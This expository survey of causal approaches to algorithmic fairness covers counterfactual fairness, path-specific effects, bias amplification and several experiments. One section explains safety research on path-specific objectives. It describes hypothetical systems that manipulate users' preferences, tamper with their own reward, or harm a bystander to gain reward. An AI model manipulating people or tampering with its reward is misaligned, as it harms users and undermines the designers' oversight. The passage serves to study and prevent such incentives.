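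In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask which theory of race the counterfactual needs. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power relations created racial categories, so it makes little sense to change one person's race and keep the rest of their life fixed. The counterfactual fits best with the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated. They don't rule out every use of counterfactuals, but they want researchers to first state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they are holding fixed.

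Kusner and colleagues had already replied to part of this objection. They see an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, experimenters can change the name on a job application to alter the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, is impatient with the wider argument and does not accept that having many components prevents race from having effects.

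The reply about names works when a decision-maker reacts to a signal of race. It is less useful for the law-school model, where the arrows from race to grades represent years of schooling and treatment by many people, which changing the name on an application would not undo. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to replace interventions with another kind of counterfactual, and shows on the same law-school data that this can change which models look acceptable.

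### Tests that change only the stated group

Language models take text as input, so researchers can change the group a text mentions and keep every other word the same. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of swap to confirm that the ordinarily trained models in their loan experiment relied on nationality.

But the swap changes A and holds X fixed, whereas the definition of counterfactual fairness lets X change as a result of A. In the test-score example, a predictor that uses only X passes the swap test even though it is counterfactually unfair. The fair predictor, X − 10A, fails the test because changing the stated group from 0 to 1 while leaving the score at 57 lowers the prediction from 57 to 47.

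A swap test therefore measures how a model uses the group stated in the text. It doesn't capture how race has already affected the rest of the application, including the applicant's schooling and grades. It can also miss a model that infers race from an address and discriminates on that basis. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such audits rest on the same mistaken view of groups that they find in causal diagrams.

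Averages can hide discrimination too. Kusner and colleagues point out that a system could treat half of the people much worse and the other half much better because of their group, and the average effect would be zero. A swap test should therefore report how each answer changes. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, researchers also need to run each version repeatedly.

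### What a causally fair policy can cost

Even with a correct causal model, counterfactual fairness may have unwelcome results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only their race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both test scores and preparation for college. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

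u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if x is in the target group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or more and measures how much a decision-maker values diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any counterfactually fair policy is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means that another policy, within the same limit on places, is better according to every one of these decision-makers, whatever their λ. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the better policies produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the target group. The theorem also covers fairness along selected causal routes and two causal criteria related to equal error rates.

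The result requires that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also requires that the values of u, and the combinations of an applicant's actual and counterfactual values, be spread smoothly. In its technical sense, "almost every" allows for exceptions, but a distribution drawn at random from a smooth range has zero probability of being one.

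A second theorem in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* implies that the only counterfactually fair policy in this example is a lottery. Some kind of applicant has the highest chance of admission, and fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in another group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. The same argument in reverse shows that all applicants must have it. If the college also knew each applicant's age, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

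This argument assumes that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of another group. It fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting admission thresholds that far apart. The test-score example assumes such a shift, of ten points, and the residual method in the law-school experiment assumes something similar. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because race probably affects people's scores differently. So counterfactual scores that nobody can observe can determine whether counterfactual fairness allows a useful admissions policy or only a lottery.

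Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to let the effects of race count against an applicant could accept these drawbacks. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather drop the constraint and include the value of diversity in the objective. Silva separates predictions from decisions, so a college can start with counterfactually fair predictions and then consider other things, such as a minimum intake from some backgrounds. This helps only if the fair predictions still distinguish between applicants.

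Silva also considers whether a fair prediction helps its recipient. A business owner who faces local prejudice may really be more likely to default, and a fair score does not change that risk. Silva suggests that society should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for lenders.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the elaborate definition of counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

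The first claim is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If each person's prediction would have the same distribution had they belonged to the other group, then so would the predictions for their whole group. And if background factors are distributed equally across groups, this counterfactual distribution matches the other group's actual one. Silva accepts the implication for simple models but not in general. A predictor may use something that influences the sensitive attribute, as country of birth influences religion. Its predictions can then differ between religions even though religion has no effect on them.

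The second half, that any predictor with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair, is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter relabel the predictor's output as the background variable U and define a new predictor that outputs U. The original output is independent of the group, and changing the group does not affect U in this new model, so the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

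Silva objects that naming a number does not make it a cause, and gives the counterexample of a predictor that scores each applicant by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean. If scores are normally distributed in both groups, this predictor satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get as members of one group and as members of the other. If ρ is 1, an applicant two standard deviations above their group's mean would also have been two standard deviations above the mean in the other group, and the predictor is fair. If ρ is 0.5, that applicant would on average have been only one standard deviation above the other group's mean, and the predictor is unfair. Since we see each person in only one group, we cannot determine ρ from any data.

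Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. Their claim concerns an analyst who has only the predictor and may choose the causal model. They also report that two simple methods for achieving demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because one of the three was a predictor that ignored the sensitive attributes, an approach Kusner and colleagues had used as an example of what not to do.

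Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent. But Rosenblatt and Witter's construction shows how easily a company could make a predictor with demographic parity look counterfactually fair if it could choose the causal model after building the predictor. An auditor would need independent justification for the causal model before using it to test the predictor.

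## Can a system be allowed some causal routes and denied others?

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the sensitive attribute on the decision, along any causal route. Many people would want a narrower rule. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine a construction agency that tests applicants' strength. The agency has good reason to use the results, even though gender affects them, but not to reject women for being women or for having children. Even the strength test would be hard to justify for hiring accountants. Applying a narrower rule requires a way to measure the effect along some routes separately from the others.

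### Switching off a route

Holding a variable fixed blocks every route that passes through it. This can isolate a direct effect but not an indirect one, because a direct arrow has no variable along it to hold fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) solved this by changing the inputs to each equation. Inputs along the chosen routes take the cause's new value and whatever follows from it, while inputs along all other routes take the values they would have had under the cause's old, *reference* value. The resulting change in the outcome is the **path-specific effect**.

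Suppose X changes from 0 to 1 in this model:

Z = X

W = Z + 2X

Y = Z + 3W

Y rises from 0 to 10. To find how much of this increase comes through X → Z → W → Y, we use the new X only in the equation for Z, which makes Z equal to 1. We use the new Z but the old X in the equation for W, so W = 1 + 0 = 1. We then use this W but the old Z in the equation for Y, so Y = 0 + 3 = 3. This route therefore accounts for 3 of the 10 points, X → W → Y accounts for 6, and X → Z → Y accounts for 1.

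### Admissions at Berkeley

In linear models like this one, the parts add up to the total. In general they don't, as the Berkeley admissions case shows. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
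| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together they admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Suppose gender can affect admission directly and through the choice of department. Write Y(a, D(a′)) for the outcome if departments treated applicants as members of gender a, but the applicants chose departments as members of gender a′ do. If no unmeasured factor affects both choice and admission, the average outcome is

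Σ_d P(admitted | a, d) · P(d | a′)

which combines one gender's admission rates with the other's choices.

With men as the reference group, combining women's admission rates with men's choices of department gives 51.5%, so the direct effect of being a woman is +7.0 points. Combining men's admission rates with women's choices gives 30.3%, so the effect through department is −14.2 points. These sum to −7.2, only about half the actual gap, because the direct effect depends on where people apply. Department A strongly favoured women, but it received 31% of the men's applications and only 6% of the women's. With women's choices, switching from women's to men's admission rates changes almost nothing. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change, which here is roughly −14.2 − 0.

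On these figures, the departments as a whole did not disfavour women. But the data don't include qualifications. If the women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the men, the department could have discriminated against women even though it admitted 82% of them.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) treats the department as an acceptable route. But some departments may have put women off by treating them badly, and the calculation would give the same result whether or not they had.

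### Constraining the model

Nabi and Shpitser turn the idea into a training method:

1. Draw the causal diagram and mark the forbidden routes.
2. Find a formula that estimates the effect along those routes from the data.
3. Fit the model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated effect within set limits.
4. For each new person, use only the features whose distributions the constraint left alone, and average over the rest.

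The last step is needed because the fitted model describes a hypothetical fair world, while new applicants come from the actual one, where discrimination may already have shaped some of their features.

Nabi and Shpitser tried the method on ProPublica's COMPAS data. They allowed race to affect predictions of reoffending through previous convictions, but not directly. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of being Black rather than white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race from the inputs lowered it to 64.0%. This constraint assumes that convictions are a fair route. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, convictions partly reflect that discrimination, and so do the constrained model's predictions.

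Accuracy fell more on Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Nabi and Shpitser forbade the direct effect of gender and all its effects through marital status. Together these changed the odds of a high income by a factor of 3.16. Limiting the factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%, because the fourth step left only gender, age and nationality to predict from. Removing gender from the inputs did not reduce accuracy, but gender could still affect the predictions through marital status.

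The constraint also applies only to an average over people, so unfair effects in opposite directions can cancel out. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which builds on this work, likewise defines the unfair effect as an average.

### Correcting each prediction

Chiappa and Gillam leave the fitted model alone and correct each person's features instead. Suppose a college predicts later performance Y from a school grade M and a test score L. The attribute A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and e and f are background factors:

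M = 50 − 10A + e

L = 20 + 5A + 0.5M + f

Y = M + L − 4A

The college forbids the direct effect of A on Y and every effect that passes through the grade, but accepts the direct effect of A on the test. A student with A = 1 has a grade of 45 and a test score of 50, so the ordinary prediction is 91. The correction has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors. Here e = 45 − 40 = 5, and f = 50 − 20 − 5 − 22.5 = 2.5.
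2. Set A to 0 in the equations for M and Y, but leave it at 1 in the equation for L.
3. Recalculate in causal order. The grade becomes 55, the test score becomes 20 + 5 + 27.5 + 2.5 = 55, and the prediction becomes 110.

The test score rises because it partly depends on the grade. The method still uses the student's own e and f, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's would average over both M and L. It follows the same steps as counterfactual fairness, except that it changes the attribute only along forbidden arrows. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* points out that forbidding every route gives counterfactual fairness.

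If the equations are wrong, the inferred background factors can absorb part of the attribute's effect, which the correction then leaves in place. To reduce this risk, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks with a hidden variable for each feature that needs correcting. They penalise the networks if the distributions of these variables differ between men and women.

One test added direct discrimination against women to the Berkeley data. A model that used the discrimination predicted 71.6% of decisions correctly, and a model that used only the department predicted 67.9%. The corrected model predicted 67.1%, so it lost little legitimate information.

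On Adult, with the same forbidden routes that Nabi and Shpitser used, the corrected predictions were 79.4% accurate after 15,000 training steps, compared with 82.7% without correction. After 20,000 steps, accuracy fell to 74.0%, which Chiappa and Gillam describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that standard, the 72% accuracy from constrained training is no better than that of a classifier that ignores its inputs. The evidence that the correction removed the unfair effect is indirect, because it depends on the hidden variables looking similar for both sexes and on the causal diagram being right.

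### Routes from a decision to its reward

These fairness methods block causal routes into a decision, while *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) blocks routes out of one.

They call part of a system's environment **delicate** if it is hard to specify a reward for and open to harmful manipulation. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them at all, let alone reward a machine for instilling the preferred ones. A system's own reward function can also be delicate, because tampering with it might remove any penalty that designers had added for tampering.

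Their **path-specific objective** scores a possible action a by

U(a, Z(ā))

This is the total reward the system would receive if it took action a but the delicate state Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. In this calculation, later decisions come from the policy the system currently expects to follow.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example. A recommender offers a user up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but clicking it turns them into a panda enthusiast who clicks on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. The path-specific objective holds the user's tastes at their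 original state, so every panda post has a 40% chance of a click. The panda sequence then averages only 0.66 clicks, and the recommender shows cats.

The proof that this removes the incentive uses the path test for instrumental control incentives. Maximising the path-specific objective is equivalent to maximising ordinary reward in an edited diagram, where no arrow leads from the action, or from anything it affects, into the delicate state. No path in that diagram runs from the decision through the delicate state to the reward, so the test rules out the incentive. The default must not depend on the action the system takes, because that would restore the path.

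The system can still respond to the delicate state. In another example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot is fetching an ice cream, and someone is standing on the shorter of two paths. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but to take the short path the robot must first push the person into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person in, while a robot with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it calculates the reward as if the person were still on the short one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

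### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click start to visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Twenty recommenders train for 2,000 steps to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. This selection can favour recommenders that make their users more predictable.

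The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they thought it fair to win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score used for selection, and tried three ways of estimating how preferences would otherwise have developed:

- keep them at their starting values;
- let each user's favourite topic grow slightly more popular at each step;
- simulate the effect of random recommendations.

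Over 100 runs, all three slowed preference drift compared with ordinary selection, and simulating random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The researchers plot the drift as curves and give no summary figure for the reduction.

Users' preferences still drifted, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, because the simulation makes users like what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more drift because they show users the same topics more often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the objective weakens the pressure to manipulate, but not the claim that it keeps preferences safe.

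### How the two uses differ

| | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A person's sensitive attribute | The system's action |
| Outcome | The decision | The reward |
| Forbidden route | For example, through marital status | Through the delicate state |
| Reference value | A baseline group | A default action |

The counterfactual about the cause is much clearer in the safety case, because a recommender can actually show different posts. Blocking only some routes does not avoid Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to counterfactuals about race. Pearl took the idea of a direct effect from an American court ruling about what an employer would have done had the employee been of another race and "everything else had been the same". *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) relays the criticism that this counterfactual reduces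 race to skin colour. In the safety case, the harder problem is the mediating variable, the user's opinions, which nobody can observe directly.

Farquhar and colleagues build on Pearl's definition. They cite a medical paper by Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser but neither of the fairness methods described here, even though Chiappa, Gillam and Everitt all worked at DeepMind. Both fields seem to have drawn on Pearl's definition, rather than one taking the idea from the other.

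In both fields, someone has to decide which routes to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue", and Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision. Neither method can detect a harmful route that its designers have marked as acceptable.

### Effects that no experiment can measure

Even with the right diagram, the forbidden effect may be impossible to measure. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain why with the AIDS drug AZT. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads patients to take antibiotics. Suppose doctors want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. They would need each patient's pneumonia status with AZT to work out its direct effect on survival, and the same patient's status without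 AZT to work out antibiotic use, but no experiment can observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a **recanting witness** because it takes a different value for each route, like a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if an open route leads to it from the cause, and both an open and a blocked route lead from it to the outcome. Z was one in this section's first example, which we could solve only because we had the equations. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot identify an effect with a recanting witness. Experiments can identify any other path-specific effect, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one variable.

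A system that acts repeatedly will usually face this problem. For example, a user's loyalty affects later clicks directly, which the objective permits. But loyal users also see more posts, which change their opinions, and the objective forbids that route. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify the necessary effects when there is more than one step. The researchers can calculate these effects in a simulation because they know every equation, but designers of a real recommender would have to rely on assumptions.

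Hidden common causes create a similar difficulty for fairness. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden factor, calculating bounds on the effect, or constraining a larger set of routes whose combined effect can be estimated. The last option works only if the effects along those routes all point the same way, because opposing effects may cancel out. They reject deleting arrows from the causal graph until the effect can be estimated, which they call "redefining success".

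*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of indirect effects that avoids nested counterfactuals and that future randomised trials could test. The theory divides the cause into parts that act separately. A nicotine patch, for instance, delivers nicotine without smoke, but it is harder to see how to divide race in this way.

MONA, the training method described earlier, gives no reward for later consequences, so nobody has to estimate how opinions would otherwise have developed.

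### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman criticise an earlier proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that users' *original* opinions would produce. They object that a system can go on manipulating people after its designers have removed the incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues treat the earlier proposal as a special case of their own.

In the objection's main example, a game company's algorithm chooses opponents for new players, and the company earns money when those players buy weapons. A longsword and an expensive, flashy mace are equally good. A player who loses to someone with the mace starts to overrate it, but also starts learning how to use it. The designers want to allow the algorithm to influence purchases through players' skill but not through their opinions of the weapons. So the algorithm has to predict what players would buy if they had learned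 about maces but still rated the weapons equally.

The algorithm has only seen players whose opinion of the mace and skill change together, so a model in which opinion causes the purchases fits the data as well as one in which skill does. The method works with the first model, but with the second the algorithm keeps matching new players against the mace, as before. More varied data would help, but the few players who learn about maces without overrating them may be unusual. If they buy the mace for its looks, for example, the algorithm will treat everyone according to those few players' tastes.

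The researchers who made the original proposal agreed in the comments that influence may still occur as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues respond by adding a third condition, that the state must be **stable** as well as delicate. A state is stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but not through random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face many different influences, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

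This condition limits what can be claimed for the method but doesn't fully answer the objection. Random fumbling pushes in all directions, whereas the game's algorithm pushes every new player towards the mace. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such systematic influence is possible when the delicate state and the reward share information, and they leave the problem to future work. In their example, the posts that a user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising, so a recommender may radicalise that user without any incentive to change their views.

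## Can fair training data produce an unfair system?

The fairness methods in the previous section aim to stop a model from copying unfair patterns in its training data. But a model can also add unfairness, even if its training labels (the outcomes it learns to predict) are fair. Ashurst and colleagues used incentive analysis, which came out of safety research, to find out when the most accurate predictor widens the gap between groups.

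### Measuring the added gap

Let a₀ be a baseline group and a₁ a marginalised one. The *average total variation* of a quantity V is the difference between the two groups' averages:

ATV(V) = E[V | A = a₁] − E[V | A = a₀]

The **introduced total variation** is the size of this gap in the predictions minus its size in the labels:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

If the measure is positive, the model has widened the gap. If it is zero, the gap in the predictions is as large as the gap in the labels, which may itself be unfair. The measure ignores direction, so a model that reversed a gap without changing its size would score zero.

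In the earlier hiring example, the gap between men's and women's pass rates is 0.012. Suppose a predictor's only input is the degree, and it is trained with *zero-one loss*, which counts wrong yes-or-no predictions. The best predictor predicts a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. Since 80% of men and 20% of women have maths degrees, the gap in predicted pass rates is 0.6, and the introduced total variation is 0.588.

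Under squared error, the best prediction is each degree's pass rate, 0.51 or 0.49. The average predictions for men and women then differ by 0.012, the same gap as in the labels. The data and inputs are the same in both versions, so the choice of loss function alone causes the added gap in the first.

For yes-or-no outcomes, separation rules out an added gap, but sufficiency does not.

### When accuracy rewards a wider gap

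Ashurst and colleagues prove a graphical test that covers every loss function. A graph admits an incentive to add a gap exactly when at least one input is useful for the prediction and not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. An input is useful if it keeps its information link in the minimal reduction. If no such input exists, some optimal predictor relies only on inputs independent of the attribute, so its average prediction is the same for every group. If one exists, they can construct equations under which every optimal predictor adds a gap. Most realistic systems will have such an input, because useful inputs unrelated to gender or race are hard to find.

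A narrower condition applies to losses termed *P-admissible* in the paper, for which the expected outcome given the inputs is an optimal prediction. These include squared error and cross-entropy, a common loss for models that output probabilities. With these losses, an incentive to add a gap also requires that the predictor does not see the attribute and that seeing it could improve the prediction. This is the graphical test for value of information. The hiring graph fails it because the degree d-separates gender from the result.

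To prove this, suppose each prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If gender is one of the inputs, or if knowing it would not change that average, the predictions are also correct for women and men separately. Averaging the predictions over all women then gives women's true average outcome, and the same holds for men, so the gap in the predictions equals the gap in the labels.

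This guarantee differs from counterfactual fairness. In the earlier grade example, the high school d-separates race from the grade, so squared error gives no incentive to widen the racial gap, but the response incentive on race remains.

### A biased test with unbiased labels

In another example, a model predicts whether music students will pass a final test, using only their result on a first test:

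gender → first test ← aptitude → final test

first test → prediction

Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test 95% of the time and low-aptitude students 5%, so men and women do equally well on it. But the first test is biased. All the high-aptitude men pass it, compared with 90% of the high-aptitude women. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of both men and women pass.

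The first test is a collider, so knowing its result connects gender with aptitude. No man who fails it has high aptitude, but about 9.5% of the women who fail it do. A predictor that doesn't know the student's gender has to give both the same score. The stated pass rates lead to these predictions:

| First test | Gender | Zero-one loss | Squared error | Squared error, gender known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
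| Fail | Man | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Fail | Woman | 0 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Pass | Man | 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Pass | Woman | 1 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| **Added gap** | | **0.05** | **0.04** | **0** |

Under zero-one loss, the gap between men's and women's average predictions equals the gap in their first-test pass rates, which are 52.5% for men and 47.5% for women. Squared error shrinks the gap slightly, to 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095) = 0.0405. If the predictor is given the student's gender, its predictions average exactly 0.5 for both groups. The table published by Ashurst and colleagues lists a prediction of 0.01 for men who fail the first test, but the pass rates imply 0.05, and 0.01 would leave a gap of about 0.02.

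Ashurst and colleagues show that if the predictor sees the sensitive attribute, a P-admissible loss never creates an incentive to add a gap, even when the equations are not linear. Kusner and colleagues' insurance example is a linear case, in which the insurer could correct for drivers' preference for red cars once it knew their race.

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* describes a similar effect in a 2022 example, in which predicting arrogance from whether someone holds a leadership position produces a gender disparity even if men and women are equally arrogant.

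### The price of using the attribute

Closing the gap between groups can make individuals worse off. Women who passed the first test now receive a score of 0.903 instead of 0.905, although about 95% of them have high aptitude. Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may find this unfair, even though women who failed gain more. The result is also not counterfactually fair. A high-aptitude woman who failed receives 0.136, but as a man she would certainly have passed the first test and received 0.907.

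The remedy also stops working if someone turns the scores into yes-or-no decisions. A cut-off at 0.5 accepts exactly the students who passed the first test, whether or not the model has gender as an input, and the gap of 0.05 returns. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and trains a predictor that has gender as an input. A cut-off at 0.5 rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

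Accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would preserve the original gap, but it would treat identical applicants differently. In the hiring example, it would also be right 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for the best predictor. Some decisions, such as how much an insurer pays a customer, need no cut-off.

Using the attribute may also be illegal. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) draw on American employment law to distinguish *treatment disparity*, where an algorithm formally treats groups differently, from *impact disparity*, where outcomes differ between groups, even unintentionally. Giving the music predictor each student's gender removes an impact disparity by creating a treatment disparity. Some developers use the attribute only during training, so the finished model doesn't take it as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that this indirectly introduces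 treatment disparity if other inputs correlate with the attribute.

Under the theorem, a developer who cannot use gender can instead look for inputs that d-separate gender from the outcome. In the music example, a direct measure of aptitude would be enough.

### When an acceptable route carries an unfair effect

The total gap can shrink while one route becomes less fair. To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues define the **path-specific introduced effect**, which compares the effect of the attribute along chosen routes in the predictions and in the labels:

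PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

Suppose human reviewers score job applications and give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree, which they consider equally valuable. They also unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates, and women make up 80% of the statistics graduates. A model that sees only the degree is trained to predict the reviewers' scores by minimising squared error. Its best prediction is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for a maths graduate and 5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 4.4 for a statistics graduate.

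The reviewers never penalised statistics, so gender has no effect on their scores through the degree. In the model's scores, this effect is (0.8 − 0.2) × (5.6 − 4.4) = 0.72. The total gap falls from 2 points to 0.72, so the introduced total variation is −1.28. An auditor who looked only at the total would see an improvement, and one who had marked the degree as a fair route might miss the problem.

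Revealing gender to this model would remove the penalty for statistics, but the model would then reproduce the reviewers' discrimination in full, scoring every man 6 and every woman 4. So the case for using the attribute depends on trusting the labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reaches a related result, that a model is more likely to inherit bias from its labels if its inputs implicitly encode group membership.

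Fair labels don't remove the problem either. If the reviewers instead rewarded coding experience, and more men had it, a model given only the degree would still score statistics graduates lower, including women with coding experience.

This is a warning for methods that constrain unfair routes, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. A model that can no longer reproduce a direct effect of gender may reproduce some of it through the degree, a route the designers have marked as acceptable. The graphical test for a path-specific introduced effect requires that a chosen route run from the attribute through a useful input to the prediction. This is essentially the response-incentive test restricted to the chosen routes.

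### How often the incentive appears

Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables to see whether the incentive is common. Of 1,000 models whose graphs met the general condition, 20% had an introduced total variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of another 1,000 that met the narrower condition, 16% exceeded the same threshold under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

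The figures show that the effect doesn't need carefully chosen numbers, though random equations are not a sample of real lenders or employers, and 0.01 is a small gap. A positive test is weak evidence by itself, since at least four-fifths of the models that met the conditions stayed below the threshold. As with the earlier incentive tests, a graph can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one without data on how the variables are distributed.

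### Bias amplification in trained models

Computer-vision researchers had been measuring a similar effect, called **bias amplification**, since at least 2017. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to describe what people in photographs were doing. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the images that the model labelled as cooking. The model outputs only the highest-scoring description, which can greatly exaggerate a modest tendency, much as zero-one loss does. Adjusting the predictions to keep each activity's gender ratio close to that in the training data cut the average amplification by 40.5% on this task, but raised men's share of cooking only to 20%.

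Balancing the training data may not be enough to make a system fair. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced the same image collection so that each activity showed men and women equally often. They then trained a second network to predict a person's gender from the outputs of a model trained on the balanced images. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% when it used the correct labels with enough random errors added to match that model's accuracy. The 21.6-point difference was slightly larger than the 20.5 points before balancing. However, the second network received numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and scores can carry more information.

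Their explanation resembles the music example. Children might appear in many cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men. If nobody has labelled the children, balancing the labels doesn't remove that connection. The researchers therefore trained the model to discard gender cues, which is the opposite of supplying gender as an input. This reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Meister (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found such cues throughout image datasets and doubts that removing them works as well as people hope.

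Imperfect training can amplify bias even without an incentive. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict one class too often, and separated the bias that accuracy requires from the bias that imperfect training causes. If three-quarters of cases are positive and the features carry little information, the most accurate classifier calls nearly every case positive. But gradient descent, the standard training method, also gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when data are scarce. If most of those features point to one class, the model over-predicts it even when both classes are equally common. In a task of labelling photographs of faces as "attractive", removing such features eliminated 95% of the bias without reducing accuracy. Ashurst and colleagues assume that training finds the optimum, so their tests would miss this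 kind of amplification.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) likewise found that amplification depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the stage of training. Amplification is also difficult to measure reliably. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the 2017 measure does not account for how common each group is, and recommended confidence intervals because results vary between training runs.

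The effect also appears in the COMPAS data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares outcomes by race using a ratio that equals 1 when the groups fare equally. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and fell to 0.38 in the predictions of a simple model trained on that data.

### Later uses

Few papers by other researchers clearly build on the 2022 theorems. The revised version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) lists the 2022 paper as an application of incentive concepts to fairness, but it is an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, so the citation comes from the original group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, defines amplification as the model's gap minus the data's gap. This is nearly the same as introduced total variation, but the paper takes the idea from Wang and Russakovsky.

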